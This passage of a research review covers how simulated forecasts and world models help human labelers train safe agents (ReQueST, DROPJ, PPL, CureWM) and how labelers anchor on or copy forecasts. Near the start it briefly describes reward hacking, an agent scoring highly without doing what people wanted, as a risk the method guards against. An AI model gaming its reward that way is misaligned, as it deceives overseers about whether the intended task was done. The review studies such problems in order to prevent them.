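| High reward, $J_+$ | Behaviour the reward model scores highly | The labeler can catch false positives | The car follows the road and takes a bend |
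| Low reward, $J_-$ | Behaviour the reward model scores badly | The data gain examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty, $J_n$ | Trajectories unlike those already labeled | The labels cover more of what could happen | The car stands still |

The high-reward queries guard against reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score without doing what the person wanted. In a navigation task, a dot had to reach a goal region on a square map. The first demonstrations led up and to the right, so the reward model at first gave high scores to the far corner, well past the goal. The algorithm generated trajectories ending in that corner, and the labeler marked them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

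The weight $\lambda$ matters because the most informative trajectory may be nonsense. Suppose trajectory A has $J = 5$ and $\log p = -40$, while B has $J = 3$ and $\log p = -10$. With $\lambda = 0$, the algorithm picks A, which scores 5 to B's 3. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it picks B, which scores 2 to A's 1. A low $\lambda$ favors strange clips that could improve the reward model a lot but that a person may not be able to make sense of, while a high $\lambda$ favors realistic clips that may give the reward model no new information.

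The best value of $\lambda$ depended on the task. An intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits. The navigation task needed $\lambda = 0$, because the agent had to learn about a trap it would almost never reach in training. In the racing game, the best clips followed the dynamics model's predictions at every step. Clips that were allowed to deviate from those predictions were incomprehensible, even at high values of $\lambda$.

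In the navigation task, methods that used labels only for real behaviour from training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. But Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics of this task by hand and let the algorithm request labels for any point on the map, so the result is weak evidence about learned simulators. When they tested the agents under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods on digits and navigation, and sometimes did worse. It did outperform them in the racing game under unchanged conditions, mostly because the other methods rarely showed the car off the road. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels, so these experiments did not test whether people can judge imaginary clips.

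### What human labelers made of the clips

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of ReQueST with human data. The agent moved through a 3D arena with three apples to eat, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

Most of the human work went into collecting data for the dynamics model. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, and the model was trained on these 160 person-hours of recordings. Labeling took 10 person-hours. The labelers watched 50-frame clips and drew a "reward sketch" under each one, a curve that rises where the agent is doing well and drops where it is in danger. Performance stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 sketches.

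Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. But the ReQueST agent ate only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three and an agent moving at random ate one.

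Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new dynamics model and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, partly because the instructions told labelers to draw the lowest possible value as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, so the clips did not have to show a fall. This works only if danger is visible in advance. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the gripper opens.

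The simulator's flaws also affected the labels. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Labelers had instructions to draw zero when a clip was too blurry to follow, and to treat an apple as absent if they were unsure. But zero was also the correct value for a clear view of an empty wall, so the reward model could not distinguish, from the labels, frames with nothing of interest from frames the labeler could not make out. A separate mark for illegible frames would have let the developers leave them out.

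ReQueST is also slow. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ran it on the racing game, where each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute. The 75 clips behind its best-scoring safe driver would have kept a labeler waiting for four hours. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, had already obtained clips as a by-product of training an agent inside the learned model. Kazantzidis and colleagues used a simpler method, taking clips from a recording of a person who drives inside the simulator for five minutes and occasionally leaves the road on purpose.

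These clips were more varied than ReQueST's, and the agents trained on them scored higher, although the evidence for the difference was weak ($p = 0.06$). In the full method, DROPJ, a labeler compares two clips and also says whether either is unsafe, and training gives more weight to preferences based on safety. The car then spent less time on the grass but covered less of the track.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested how much error the method tolerates. When they trained the simulator on 25 recorded drives instead of 600, it could barely render a bend. The DROPJ car still drove almost as well, because the labels only had to teach it to stay on the road. Wrong labels could do more damage. DROPJ's performance fell only slightly when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, but it collapsed when more than about 15% of the answers about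 pairs with an unsafe event were wrong. Most of the labels came from one person and the errors were artificial, so 15% is only a rough guide.

### Turning one correction into several labels

A forecast can also help someone who is supervising an agent live. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) drew a car's predicted path on the screen of a driving simulator. A row of dots showed where the car would be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it repeated its current action. The dots were green if the path was safe and red if it led to a collision. The supervisor could take over with a gamepad.

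When the supervisor takes over before the car gets into trouble, the recordings contain few dangerous situations, and the agent learns little about how to act in them. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) uses predicted states to fill this gap. Suppose the agent proposes action $a_n$ in state $s$ and the supervisor chooses $a_h$ instead. PPL records that the supervisor prefers $a_h$ to $a_n$ in $s$ and in the next $L$ states the car was predicted to reach without the takeover, $\tilde s_1, \dots, \tilde s_L$.

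The supervisor never acted in those later states, so the extra labels are guesses. If the car is heading for a parked van and the supervisor steers left, steering left is probably still correct two steps later. Ten steps later the car may already be touching the van, and braking might be better.

For each label, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s)\big)$$

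where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ play the same roles as in the RLHS theorem. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's log-probabilities in place of reward scores. A second term trains the agent to imitate what the supervisor did during takeovers.

Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the agent's policy $\pi_n$ can be than the supervisor's policy $\pi_h$. Here $J$ is a policy's expected return, not the query score in ReQueST, and $D$ is how far apart the two policies are on average in the labeled states, on a scale from 0 to 1:

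$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) \le \big(D + 2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}\big)\,\frac{U}{1-\gamma}, \qquad D^2 \le \frac{\beta M^2}{8} + \frac{\epsilon}{2\beta} + \frac{2(\beta M + \log 2)}{\beta}\,\delta_{\text{pref}}$$

Two error terms depend directly on $L$. The label error $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the recorded preferences differ from those the supervisor would have given in the predicted states. The coverage error $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the labeled states differ from the states the agent actually visits. The other terms are constants or depend on training. $U$ is the most that a single action can change the return, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $M$ limits how much either policy's log-probabilities vary between actions, and $\epsilon$ is how much worse the agent fits the labels than the supervisor's own policy does.

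A larger $L$ adds more of the dangerous states ahead, which lowers $\delta_{\text{dist}}$, but it also applies the supervisor's correction to more situations it may not suit, which raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$. The bound is too loose to use for choosing $L$. $D$ can never exceed 1, but with $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, a label error of about 0.07 already puts the upper bound on $D$ above 1. The theorem does predict the pattern seen in the driving task, where success rose as $L$ went from 2 to 4 and declined at longer horizons. At the best setting, each correction covered less than half a second of predicted driving.

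Five university students took part in the human experiments. With PPL, people drove for 2,900 of the 10,000 training steps, and the resulting agent completed 76% of its test drives. The whole PPL session took about 12 minutes. With PVP, an earlier method that also learns from takeovers but does not use predicted states, people drove for 4,900 steps and the agent completed 46%. A human driver completed 95%.

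This comparison does not isolate the effect of the display. PPL also trains the agent differently from PVP, and Cai and colleagues report no run in which people used PPL with the dots switched off. Their experiments with a simulated supervisor suggest that the training method matters a lot. The supervisor checked the same kind of predicted path under every method to decide when to take over, yet PPL reached 80% success and PVP 56%. When they removed the preference labels from PPL, leaving only imitation, success fell from 81% to 42%. The dots may well have helped people step in sooner, but how much they helped is unknown.

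Cai and colleagues also used the simulated supervisor to test bad forecasts by adding random noise to the predicted states. PPL still beat every other method with noise of up to 25% of a state's size in driving and table-wiping tasks, and up to 12.5% in a task where a robot arm fits a ring over a peg. A cruder predictor, which assumed that all other traffic was standing still, lowered driving success only from 81% to 78%. These results are encouraging, but a forecaster that always errs in the same direction is more dangerous than one with random errors, which partly cancel out over many labels.

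### Simulators that predict success

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a bias in video world models for robots. These models take camera images and a planned series of movements and generate a video of what will happen. In the study, a robot arm had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. The researchers took 15 series of movements that had failed on the real arm, for example because the grip was too weak, and had a world model generate a video of each. Three volunteers watched the videos without seeing the real outcomes.

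Volunteers watched a model's predicted videos of 15 series of movements that had really failed and 5 that had really succeeded. The model had adapted to the scene by training only on successful demonstrations. By majority vote, the volunteers judged that 8 of the 15 failures and 3 of the 5 successes had succeeded. After a repair to the model, they judged that none of the failures and all 5 of the successes had.

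The volunteers could always choose "unclear", but nobody did, and they agreed closely with one another. The adapted model produced clear videos of things that would not happen, whereas in the apple arena the picture dissolved when a prediction broke down, so labelers could see the failure.

Xu and colleagues suggest a cause in the training data. Robot recordings often show only one series of movements from each starting point. Suppose the action in every situation $x$ is $\pi(x)$. Then for any predictor $f(x, a)$, the predictor $h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ ignores the action and fits the data equally well. If the arm always grips firmly in the recordings, a model can correctly predict that the cup rises in them without taking account of the grip. A model can therefore fit such data without learning what actions do, though this does not prove that the real models failed for this reason.

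CureWM fixes this by training the model on different actions from the same starting point. Xu and colleagues take a successful demonstration, keep its beginning and change the rest so that the gripper holds too loosely, lets go too early or tilts. They run each changed version on the real arm, record what happens, and train the model further on both the failures and the successes. Given one success and one failure from the same starting point, a model that ignores the actions can do no better than predict a 50% chance of success for each.

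The repaired model had also had more training than the one the volunteers compared it with, so an automatic test compared it with a model given equally long extra training on successes alone. The test checked whether each predicted ending looked more like the recorded success or the recorded failure. In two rounds with 30 failures in total, the model trained on successes alone predicted success-like endings for 27, and the repaired model for 10. The automatic test rated videos as successful more often than the volunteers did, but it also favored the repaired model.

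A model can also look repaired when it has only started predicting failure more often, and a model that predicts failure after every action is no more useful to labelers than one that always predicts success. In one set of simulated tasks, CureWM reduced the share of failures that the model scored as successes from 80% to 30%, but the share of successes it scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. In another set, the repaired model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also scored 99% of successes as failures.

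For the repair, a developer has to make the robot fail on purpose and record the results. This may have to be done for each new task, since repairing the model on cups did not help it predict failures at picking up cubes. Another option is to correct the simulator with preference labels, as in *RENEW* (2026). In simple simulated worlds, models trained on such labels alone needed about a million of them to match models trained on 1,000 recorded transitions, but 1,600 labels were enough to reduce the errors of models that had already had ordinary training.

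An optimistic simulator affects labels differently depending on what they describe. In ReQueST and DROPJ, they describe the states shown on the screen, so a labeler who marks a picture of a safely held cup as good is right about the picture, even if the real cup would have fallen. The simulator still does harm because the labeler sees too few failures to mark, and because the agent later plans with the same simulator and chooses a weak grip when the simulator wrongly predicts that the cup will rise.

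If the labels instead describe the actions themselves, as when a labeler decides which of two proposed movements is better, they are wrong. Suppose one movement would succeed and the other would fail, and the labeler picks whichever video looks successful, or flips a coin if the two look alike. With the adapted model, 60% of the successes and 53% of the failures looked successful, so the labeler would pick the right movement only 53% of the time. With the repaired model's rates, the labeler would always be right. Five successful clips are too few to make these figures precise, but the adapted model's videos clearly gave a labeler little information about which movement would succeed.

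## How much information a forecast adds to a label

A more accurate robot simulator would improve the labeler's beliefs about what each movement leads to, but it would not change how good the labeler thinks it is to have a cup on the table or on the floor. A rating depends on both, so measuring what a forecast contributes requires separating them.

### Separating beliefs from values

The expected utility of an action $a$ is $\sum_o p(o \mid a)\, u(o)$. A model can supply the probabilities $p$, and the labeler can supply the values $u$. The labeler can either read the forecast and rate the whole action, or rate each outcome $o$ without considering its likelihood and let software compute the sum.

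In the television example, a labeler using the second method would rate three outcomes: a cheap set that works (10), a cheap set that fails (−6) and the expensive set (7). If a better forecaster later raises the cheap set's chance of working from 40% to 90%, its score rises to 8.4, above the expensive set's 7, and nobody has to relabel anything. A developer couldn't update ratings of whole answers this way, because nobody would know what probability each labeler had in mind.

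The second method needs a numerical value for each outcome, not just a ranking. If failure were worth −20 instead of −6, the cheap set would need a 90% chance of working, rather than 81%, to be the better choice, even though the three outcomes would be ranked the same. The forecaster's errors also directly affect the score. A labeler who owns that television can discount a bad forecast when rating the whole answer, but can't use this knowledge when rating only outcomes.

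Ordinary preference labels reflect both what labelers want and what they believe will happen, and a learning algorithm can mistake one for the other. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly on a grid. A labeler who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. If the grid doesn't wrap around and the algorithm assumes the labeler knows this, it will infer that the labeler likes the left edge.

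To fix this, they score each clip as $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$, the rewards in the clip plus the labeler's estimate of the reward that will follow its last state. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how people choose, fitting both parts recovers the labeler's goals $r$ even if the estimate $V$ rests on false beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also tries to infer values from feedback by modelling what the evaluator believes. These methods correct for mistaken beliefs after the rating, while showing a forecast is meant to correct them beforehand.

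A forecast also has to assume how well the policy will behave later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) compares a short drive along a cliff edge with a longer drive that avoids it. The short route is better for a perfect driver but worse for a car that will still make mistakes after training. In the paper's human study, priming participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A forecast that assumed perfect driving could therefore lead labelers to prefer the cliff route, and the trained car might then drive off the edge.

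### Bits and payoffs

Mutual information measures how much a label $L$ reveals about the truth $T$:

$$I(L;T) = \sum_{l,t} p(l,t)\, \log_2 \frac{p(l,t)}{p(l)\,p(t)}$$

It is zero if the label is unrelated to the truth. Suppose one of two answers is really better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and a labeler picks correctly with probability $c$ in either case. The formula becomes

$$I(L;T) = 1 + c \log_2 c + (1-c)\log_2(1-c)$$

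A perfect label carries 1 bit of information. A label that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits, and one that is right 80% of the time carries 0.278. A forecast that raised a labeler's accuracy from 60% to 80% would make each label nearly ten times as informative. The labeler using the optimistic robot simulator was right 53% of the time, and a label with that accuracy carries less than 0.003 bits.

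Measuring information in bits leaves out what is at stake. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of information as the rise in expected payoff for someone who uses a signal as well as possible. In its weather example, the payoff is −50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, −100 for getting caught in the rain without one, and 0 otherwise. If rain is 50% likely, the best plan without a forecast is always to carry the umbrella, for an average payoff of −25.

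A forecast that is right 60% of the time is useless here, because the walker should carry the umbrella whatever it predicts. When it predicts dry weather, the chance of rain is still 40%, and carrying the umbrella makes sense whenever that chance is above one third. A forecast that is right 80% of the time reduces the average loss by 10, to 15. Weak labels are more useful in training than a weak forecast is to this walker, because a reward model can pool thousands of them. But pooling works well only if the labels' errors are largely independent.

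### What happens when labelers share a forecast

Suppose five labelers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that at least three are right is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.837$$

If eleven labelers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. If a developer shows all eleven the same forecast, which is right 80% of the time, and they all copy it, each labeler becomes more accurate but the majority is right only 80% of the time. Adding more labelers who copy the forecast doesn't help.

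The developer could also collect independent labels and keep the forecast as a separate source. If the forecast's errors are unrelated to the labelers' errors, the best rule is to use the forecast when the labelers split 3–2 and the majority label when they vote 4–1 or 5–0.

| What the developer uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five labels copied from the forecast | 80.0% |
| Five independent labels | 83.7% |
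| Five independent labels and the forecast | 88.1% |

The quantity that matters is what a label adds for someone who already has the forecast $F$. This is the conditional mutual information $I(L;T \mid F)$, and the total is

$$I(L,F;T) = I(F;T) + I(L;T \mid F)$$

A label copied from the forecast contains 0.278 bits of information about the truth, but it adds nothing to what the forecast already provides. An independent label that is right 70% of the time contains only 0.119 bits, yet adds 0.077 bits to the forecast. A developer who checked the accuracy of each label separately would therefore prefer the copied ones. Copied labels add no information whether labelers copy out of haste, habit or a sensible judgment that the forecaster knows more.

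But it applies only to the question the forecast answers. A labeler who accepts that the television has a 40% chance of working still has to decide how bad a wasted weekend is, which the forecast doesn't cover. Deferring to the forecast on the probability does no harm if the labeler knows nothing the forecaster doesn't. The label stops reflecting the labeler's values only if the forecast also implies which answer to choose and the labeler follows it.

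Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much more annotators agree when they see the same suggestions. In the main part of a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, groups of five assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Of the themes GPT-4 suggested, 40% were chosen by at least three of the five annotators when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81–87% when they could. The share chosen by all five rose from 8% to 28–38%.

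GPT-4's measured performance rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the assisted labels were used as the standard, although its answers were the same. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 occurrences to 19. Some of the change may have been improvement, because the annotators were interpreting texts and no later event could prove them right or wrong. But a majority vote among people who have all read the same suggestion is weak evidence either way. Experts are influenced too. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

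Using several models restores less independence than one might expect, because their errors tend to be similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. If $n$ equally good forecasters have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as that of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent forecasters, which is about 1.2 for these three models. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so the average of three people's forecasts would be about as precise as that of two independent ones.

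Part of the correlation comes from chance rather than shared mistakes. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads make the same error on every toss, though neither has made a mistake. The models are also old now. Still, *JABER* (2026), which proposes a quality-control method for annotation by people and models, treats shared bias as a current problem for model judges, especially those that share a model family, training data or prompt.

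Developers can keep labels independent by asking for each label before showing the forecast. If the two agree, the developer accepts the answer, and if they disagree, a second labeler who hasn't seen the forecast decides. With the accuracies used above, this method gives the right answer 82.6% of the time, almost as often as five independent labelers, and needs 1.38 labels on average. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies this kind of combination, in which people and models judge separately, using data that include 1,055 forecasts of geopolitical events by 111 people.

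### Whether people forecast better with a model's help

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with chatbots, run in November 2023. The 991 participants predicted six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model told to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A second group could consult the same model told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

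The good assistant cut people's average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately poor one cut it by 28%. Without one confusing question about Bitcoin's computing power, the reductions were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the poor one. It is surprising that the poor assistant helped at all, because when asked directly it had overestimated the refugee figure by 471% and the number of new AI papers by 322%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. People could also enter any number, so even a poor estimate may have kept them from guessing wildly. Since every group used a chatbot, the experiment can't show how much either assistant improved on unaided judgment.

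The group results at least partly fit what copied labels would produce. Without the Bitcoin question, the average error of each group's median forecast was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. The poor assistant made individuals more accurate but their median much less accurate. This is only a hint, because the poor assistant's group had the most accurate median when all six questions were included. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites other research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate.

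A newer pilot by Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, used live questions from Polymarket, a betting site for future events. It scored forecasts by their squared error, multiplied by 100, so that always answering 50% gives 25 and lower is better. People without AI scored 14.7, and four models working alone averaged 5.5. Ming sorted the 42 people who had a model's help by how they had used it:

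| How people used the model | Number of people | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted its answer with little reasoning of their own | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

These differences are striking but hard to interpret. Ming didn't assign people to a style, and those who reasoned with the model also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. People worked in teams of three, so each group contains fewer independent observations than people. The adopters did worse than even the weakest model, which scored 7.1, so they can't have copied the model's answers faithfully.

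A larger experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that asking for a guess first can work, although the second row seems to suggest otherwise. They had 421 people estimate house prices and then revise their estimates after seeing a model's prediction, which reduced the average error by about six percentage points. They compared two models of nearly equal accuracy. One used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants, so it could add more information to their estimates, and it reduced their error slightly more (6.2 points against 6.0). When the screen also highlighted where a prediction contained information people tended to lack, the difference was larger (6.9 points against 5.3).

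A model's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how much it helps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point in theory, noting that a model may become more accurate by getting better at what its user already knows. People can also leave useful information unused. In data on detecting faked videos, Guo and colleagues found that a model's predictions held about 65% of the available information value and people's unaided judgments about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the predictions held only about 30%.

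Much of the difficulty is that people rarely know how far to trust a forecast. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone in this position can use one and still be sure of improving on average. In their model, people start from their own estimate and move it by a fraction of the AI's surprise, the part of its forecast that they couldn't have predicted from their own. A fraction that is guaranteed to help exists only if

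$$\gamma < \delta \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(h \mid \theta)}{\text{Var}(h)}$$

Here $h$ is the person's estimate and $\theta$ is the truth, so the ratio is the share of variation in the estimates that is error. The lowest covariance between forecast and truth that the person is willing to assume is $\delta$, and the highest possible covariance between the two sets of errors is $\gamma$. With $\delta = 0.4$, someone whose estimates are half error can tolerate a $\gamma$ of up to 0.2, while an expert whose estimates are one tenth error can tolerate only 0.04. A person who knew exactly how good the forecast was could benefit from any new information in it.

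Byun and Wilder then compared GPT-5's errors with people's. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96, and combining the two sets of forecasts brought no gain over people's forecasts after statistical correction. The human forecasts were oddly poor before correction. Their squared error was 0.514, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives 0.25, so the correlation may not be the same for competent forecasters. On the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22 and combining the forecasts helped slightly.

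Prompting GPT-5 for contrarian reasoning made this second correlation negative (−0.34). GPT-5's own forecasts got worse, but the combined forecast improved, with a squared error of 0.0049 instead of 0.0051. The gain is tiny, but it shows that a less accurate forecast can be more useful to someone who already has a view. No other prompt produced a negative correlation on either dataset.

Forecasting systems have improved since most of these experiments were run. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. On public events like those in the benchmark, an ordinary labeler can now add little to a good system's probabilities. Labelers may still know things about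 their own work or customers that no system has seen. The benchmark also doesn't test forecasts of what would happen if a particular person followed particular advice.

### Forecasts that show several futures

Most of these forecasts were single numbers. For an open-ended event such as a conversation, a forecaster can instead list several possible futures with a probability for each. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu et al., 2026) gives the example of a seller choosing whether to ask $90 or $80, where the buyer would accept $90 with probability 0.6 and $80 with probability 0.9. The buyer is more likely than not to accept either price, so a seller who knew only the most likely reply would ask $90. But the expected revenue is $54 from asking $90 and $72 from asking $80.

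Pham and colleagues' model, DSWM, makes such a forecast for each action an AI agent is considering. It predicts groups of similar replies, each with a probability, a typical reply, and the average results right after the reply and at the end of the conversation. It lists results such as revenue and lost privacy separately, so readers can decide how much each one matters. To get training data, they saved a simulated conversation at one point, repeated the same action 50 times with language models playing the other people, and counted how often each kind of reply occurred.

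A second language model read the forecasts and chose what to do. Removing parts of the forecast shows which parts its choices depended on. The table gives results for three of the five test environments, and higher is better.

| What guided the choice | Customer's gain in a marketplace | Goal score in role-play (0–10) | Goals met in scenes from scripts (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full forecast | 272.8 | 8.21 | 0.72 |
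| All replies treated as equally likely | 254.6 | 8.16 | 0.68 |
| Most likely reply only | 243.9 | 7.87 | 0.67 |
| Expected values without the replies | 272.8 | 7.98 | 0.60 |
| Automatic choice of the highest computed utility | 272.8 | 7.96 | 0.69 |

Dropping the less likely replies made results worse in every environment. The last two rows show that having a computer work out the sum was enough in the marketplace, where success is an amount of money. In the other four environments, a decision-maker that could read the replies did better than the automatic rule, probably because goals like keeping a friendship are harder to capture in a few numbers. Some of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs.

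Pham and colleagues didn't test the forecasts on people, who may have more trouble than a language model weighing four futures with probabilities. Fifty simulations can also miss rare events. An event with a 1% chance, like the bridge collapse in Christiano's example, has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 independent runs, and a labeler could easily take its absence from the list as a sign of safety. The averages can also hide risk. A group of replies with an average gain of 50 dollars might bring 50 every time, or nothing half the time and 100 the other half, and the labeler can't tell which from the average.

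## Anchoring and automation bias

The more reliable a forecast is, the more it should move a labeler's judgment, but people follow this rule only loosely. Anchoring means giving the first value seen more weight than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without adequately checking contrary evidence. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a forecast that is better than their own guess.

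### The right weight for a forecast

Suppose a labeler has to estimate how satisfied a customer will be, from 0 to 100. The labeler's own estimate is 40 and the forecast is 80. A simple model treats the final judgment as a weighted average:

$$\text{judgment} = (1-w)\cdot\text{own estimate} + w\cdot\text{forecast}$$

The weight $w$ is 0 for a labeler who ignores the forecast and 1 for one who copies it. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate weight is

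$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_f$ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the labeler's and the forecaster's errors. This weights each estimate in proportion to its precision, $1/\sigma^2$. If the labeler is typically off by 10 points and the forecaster by 20, the right weight is 100/500 = 0.2 and the best judgment is 48. A labeler who splits the difference says 60.

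The typical error of the combined judgment is $\sqrt{(1-w)^2\sigma_o^2 + w^2\sigma_f^2}$. At a weight of 0.2 it is 8.9 points, a small improvement on 10. At 0.5 it is 11.2, so this labeler would do better without the forecast. The forecast helps only if the weight stays below 0.4, twice the best weight. Too little weight also makes the error larger than necessary. If the forecaster's typical error were 5 points, the best weight would be 0.8 and the combined error 4.5, but a labeler who used 0.3 would have an error of 7.2.

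Shared mistakes change the right weight. If the two errors have correlation $\rho$, it becomes

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_o^2 - \rho\,\sigma_o\sigma_f}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_o\sigma_f}$$

With errors of 10 and 20 and a correlation of 0.5, this is zero, and the labeler should ignore the forecast.

Labelers who share a forecast also share its errors, so the right weight for one labeler can be too high for a large group. If 100 labelers each have an independent error of 10 points, their average has a typical error of 1 point. That error rises to 4.1 points if they all give the same forecast a weight of 0.2, and to 10 points at a weight of 0.5. These figures assume the labelers have no bias in common. If a confident answer misleads nearly all of them, a forecast can still improve the average.

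For yes-or-no judgments, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, represent the weight a person gives an AI's prediction as an exponent, $\beta$. In their model, the person raises the odds suggested by the prediction to the power $\beta$, then multiplies the result by the odds suggested by the case itself. $\beta$ is 1 for an unbiased person and higher for an anchored one. Suppose a labeler's own reading favors answer A by 5 to 1, but a forecast that is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) favors answer B. With $\beta = 1$, the labeler should still choose A, at odds of 5 to 4. With $\beta = 2$, the forecast counts as 16 to 1, and the labeler chooses B.

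### Random numbers and real advice

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, an irrelevant number shifted people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, report an experiment in which people estimated percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants, who said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel and then gave their estimate. The median estimate was 25% for people who got a 10 and 45% for people who got a 65. The anchors differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.36 on the anchor. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

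People also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

Anchoring can make even a correct forecast misleading. Given a choice of two bets, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, returning the marble each time, than on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins only 48% of the time, and the second wins 50%. A labeler who reads that each of seven steps in a plan has a 90% chance of working could overrate the plan in the same way, unless the forecast also gives the probability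 that the whole plan works.

Research on advice measures more directly how much weight people give it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the usual procedure, in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

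So people take an adviser's quality into account, but perhaps not enough. Under the formula above, an adviser with twice a person's error should get a weight of 0.2, and one with half the error should get 0.8. The descriptions in these experiments may not have implied differences that large. Still, people gave a neutral adviser a weight of 37%, which is very close to the weight they gave the wheel.

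People usually give good advice too little weight. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, notes that people combine other people's estimates accurately but go wrong when one of the estimates is their own. *Receiving other people's advice* adds that people who know more discount advice more, and that people give advice less weight the further it is from their first opinion. This protects labels from absurd forecasts, but it also means that a forecast has the least influence on labelers whose first opinions are furthest from it, including those who are badly wrong.

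These results seem to conflict with the wheel experiment, where people gave an outside number too much weight. Order may explain part of the difference, because advice experiments ask people for their own estimate before showing them the advice, which gives them an anchor of their own. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this as one explanation for why people discount advice. Another is that they know the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's.

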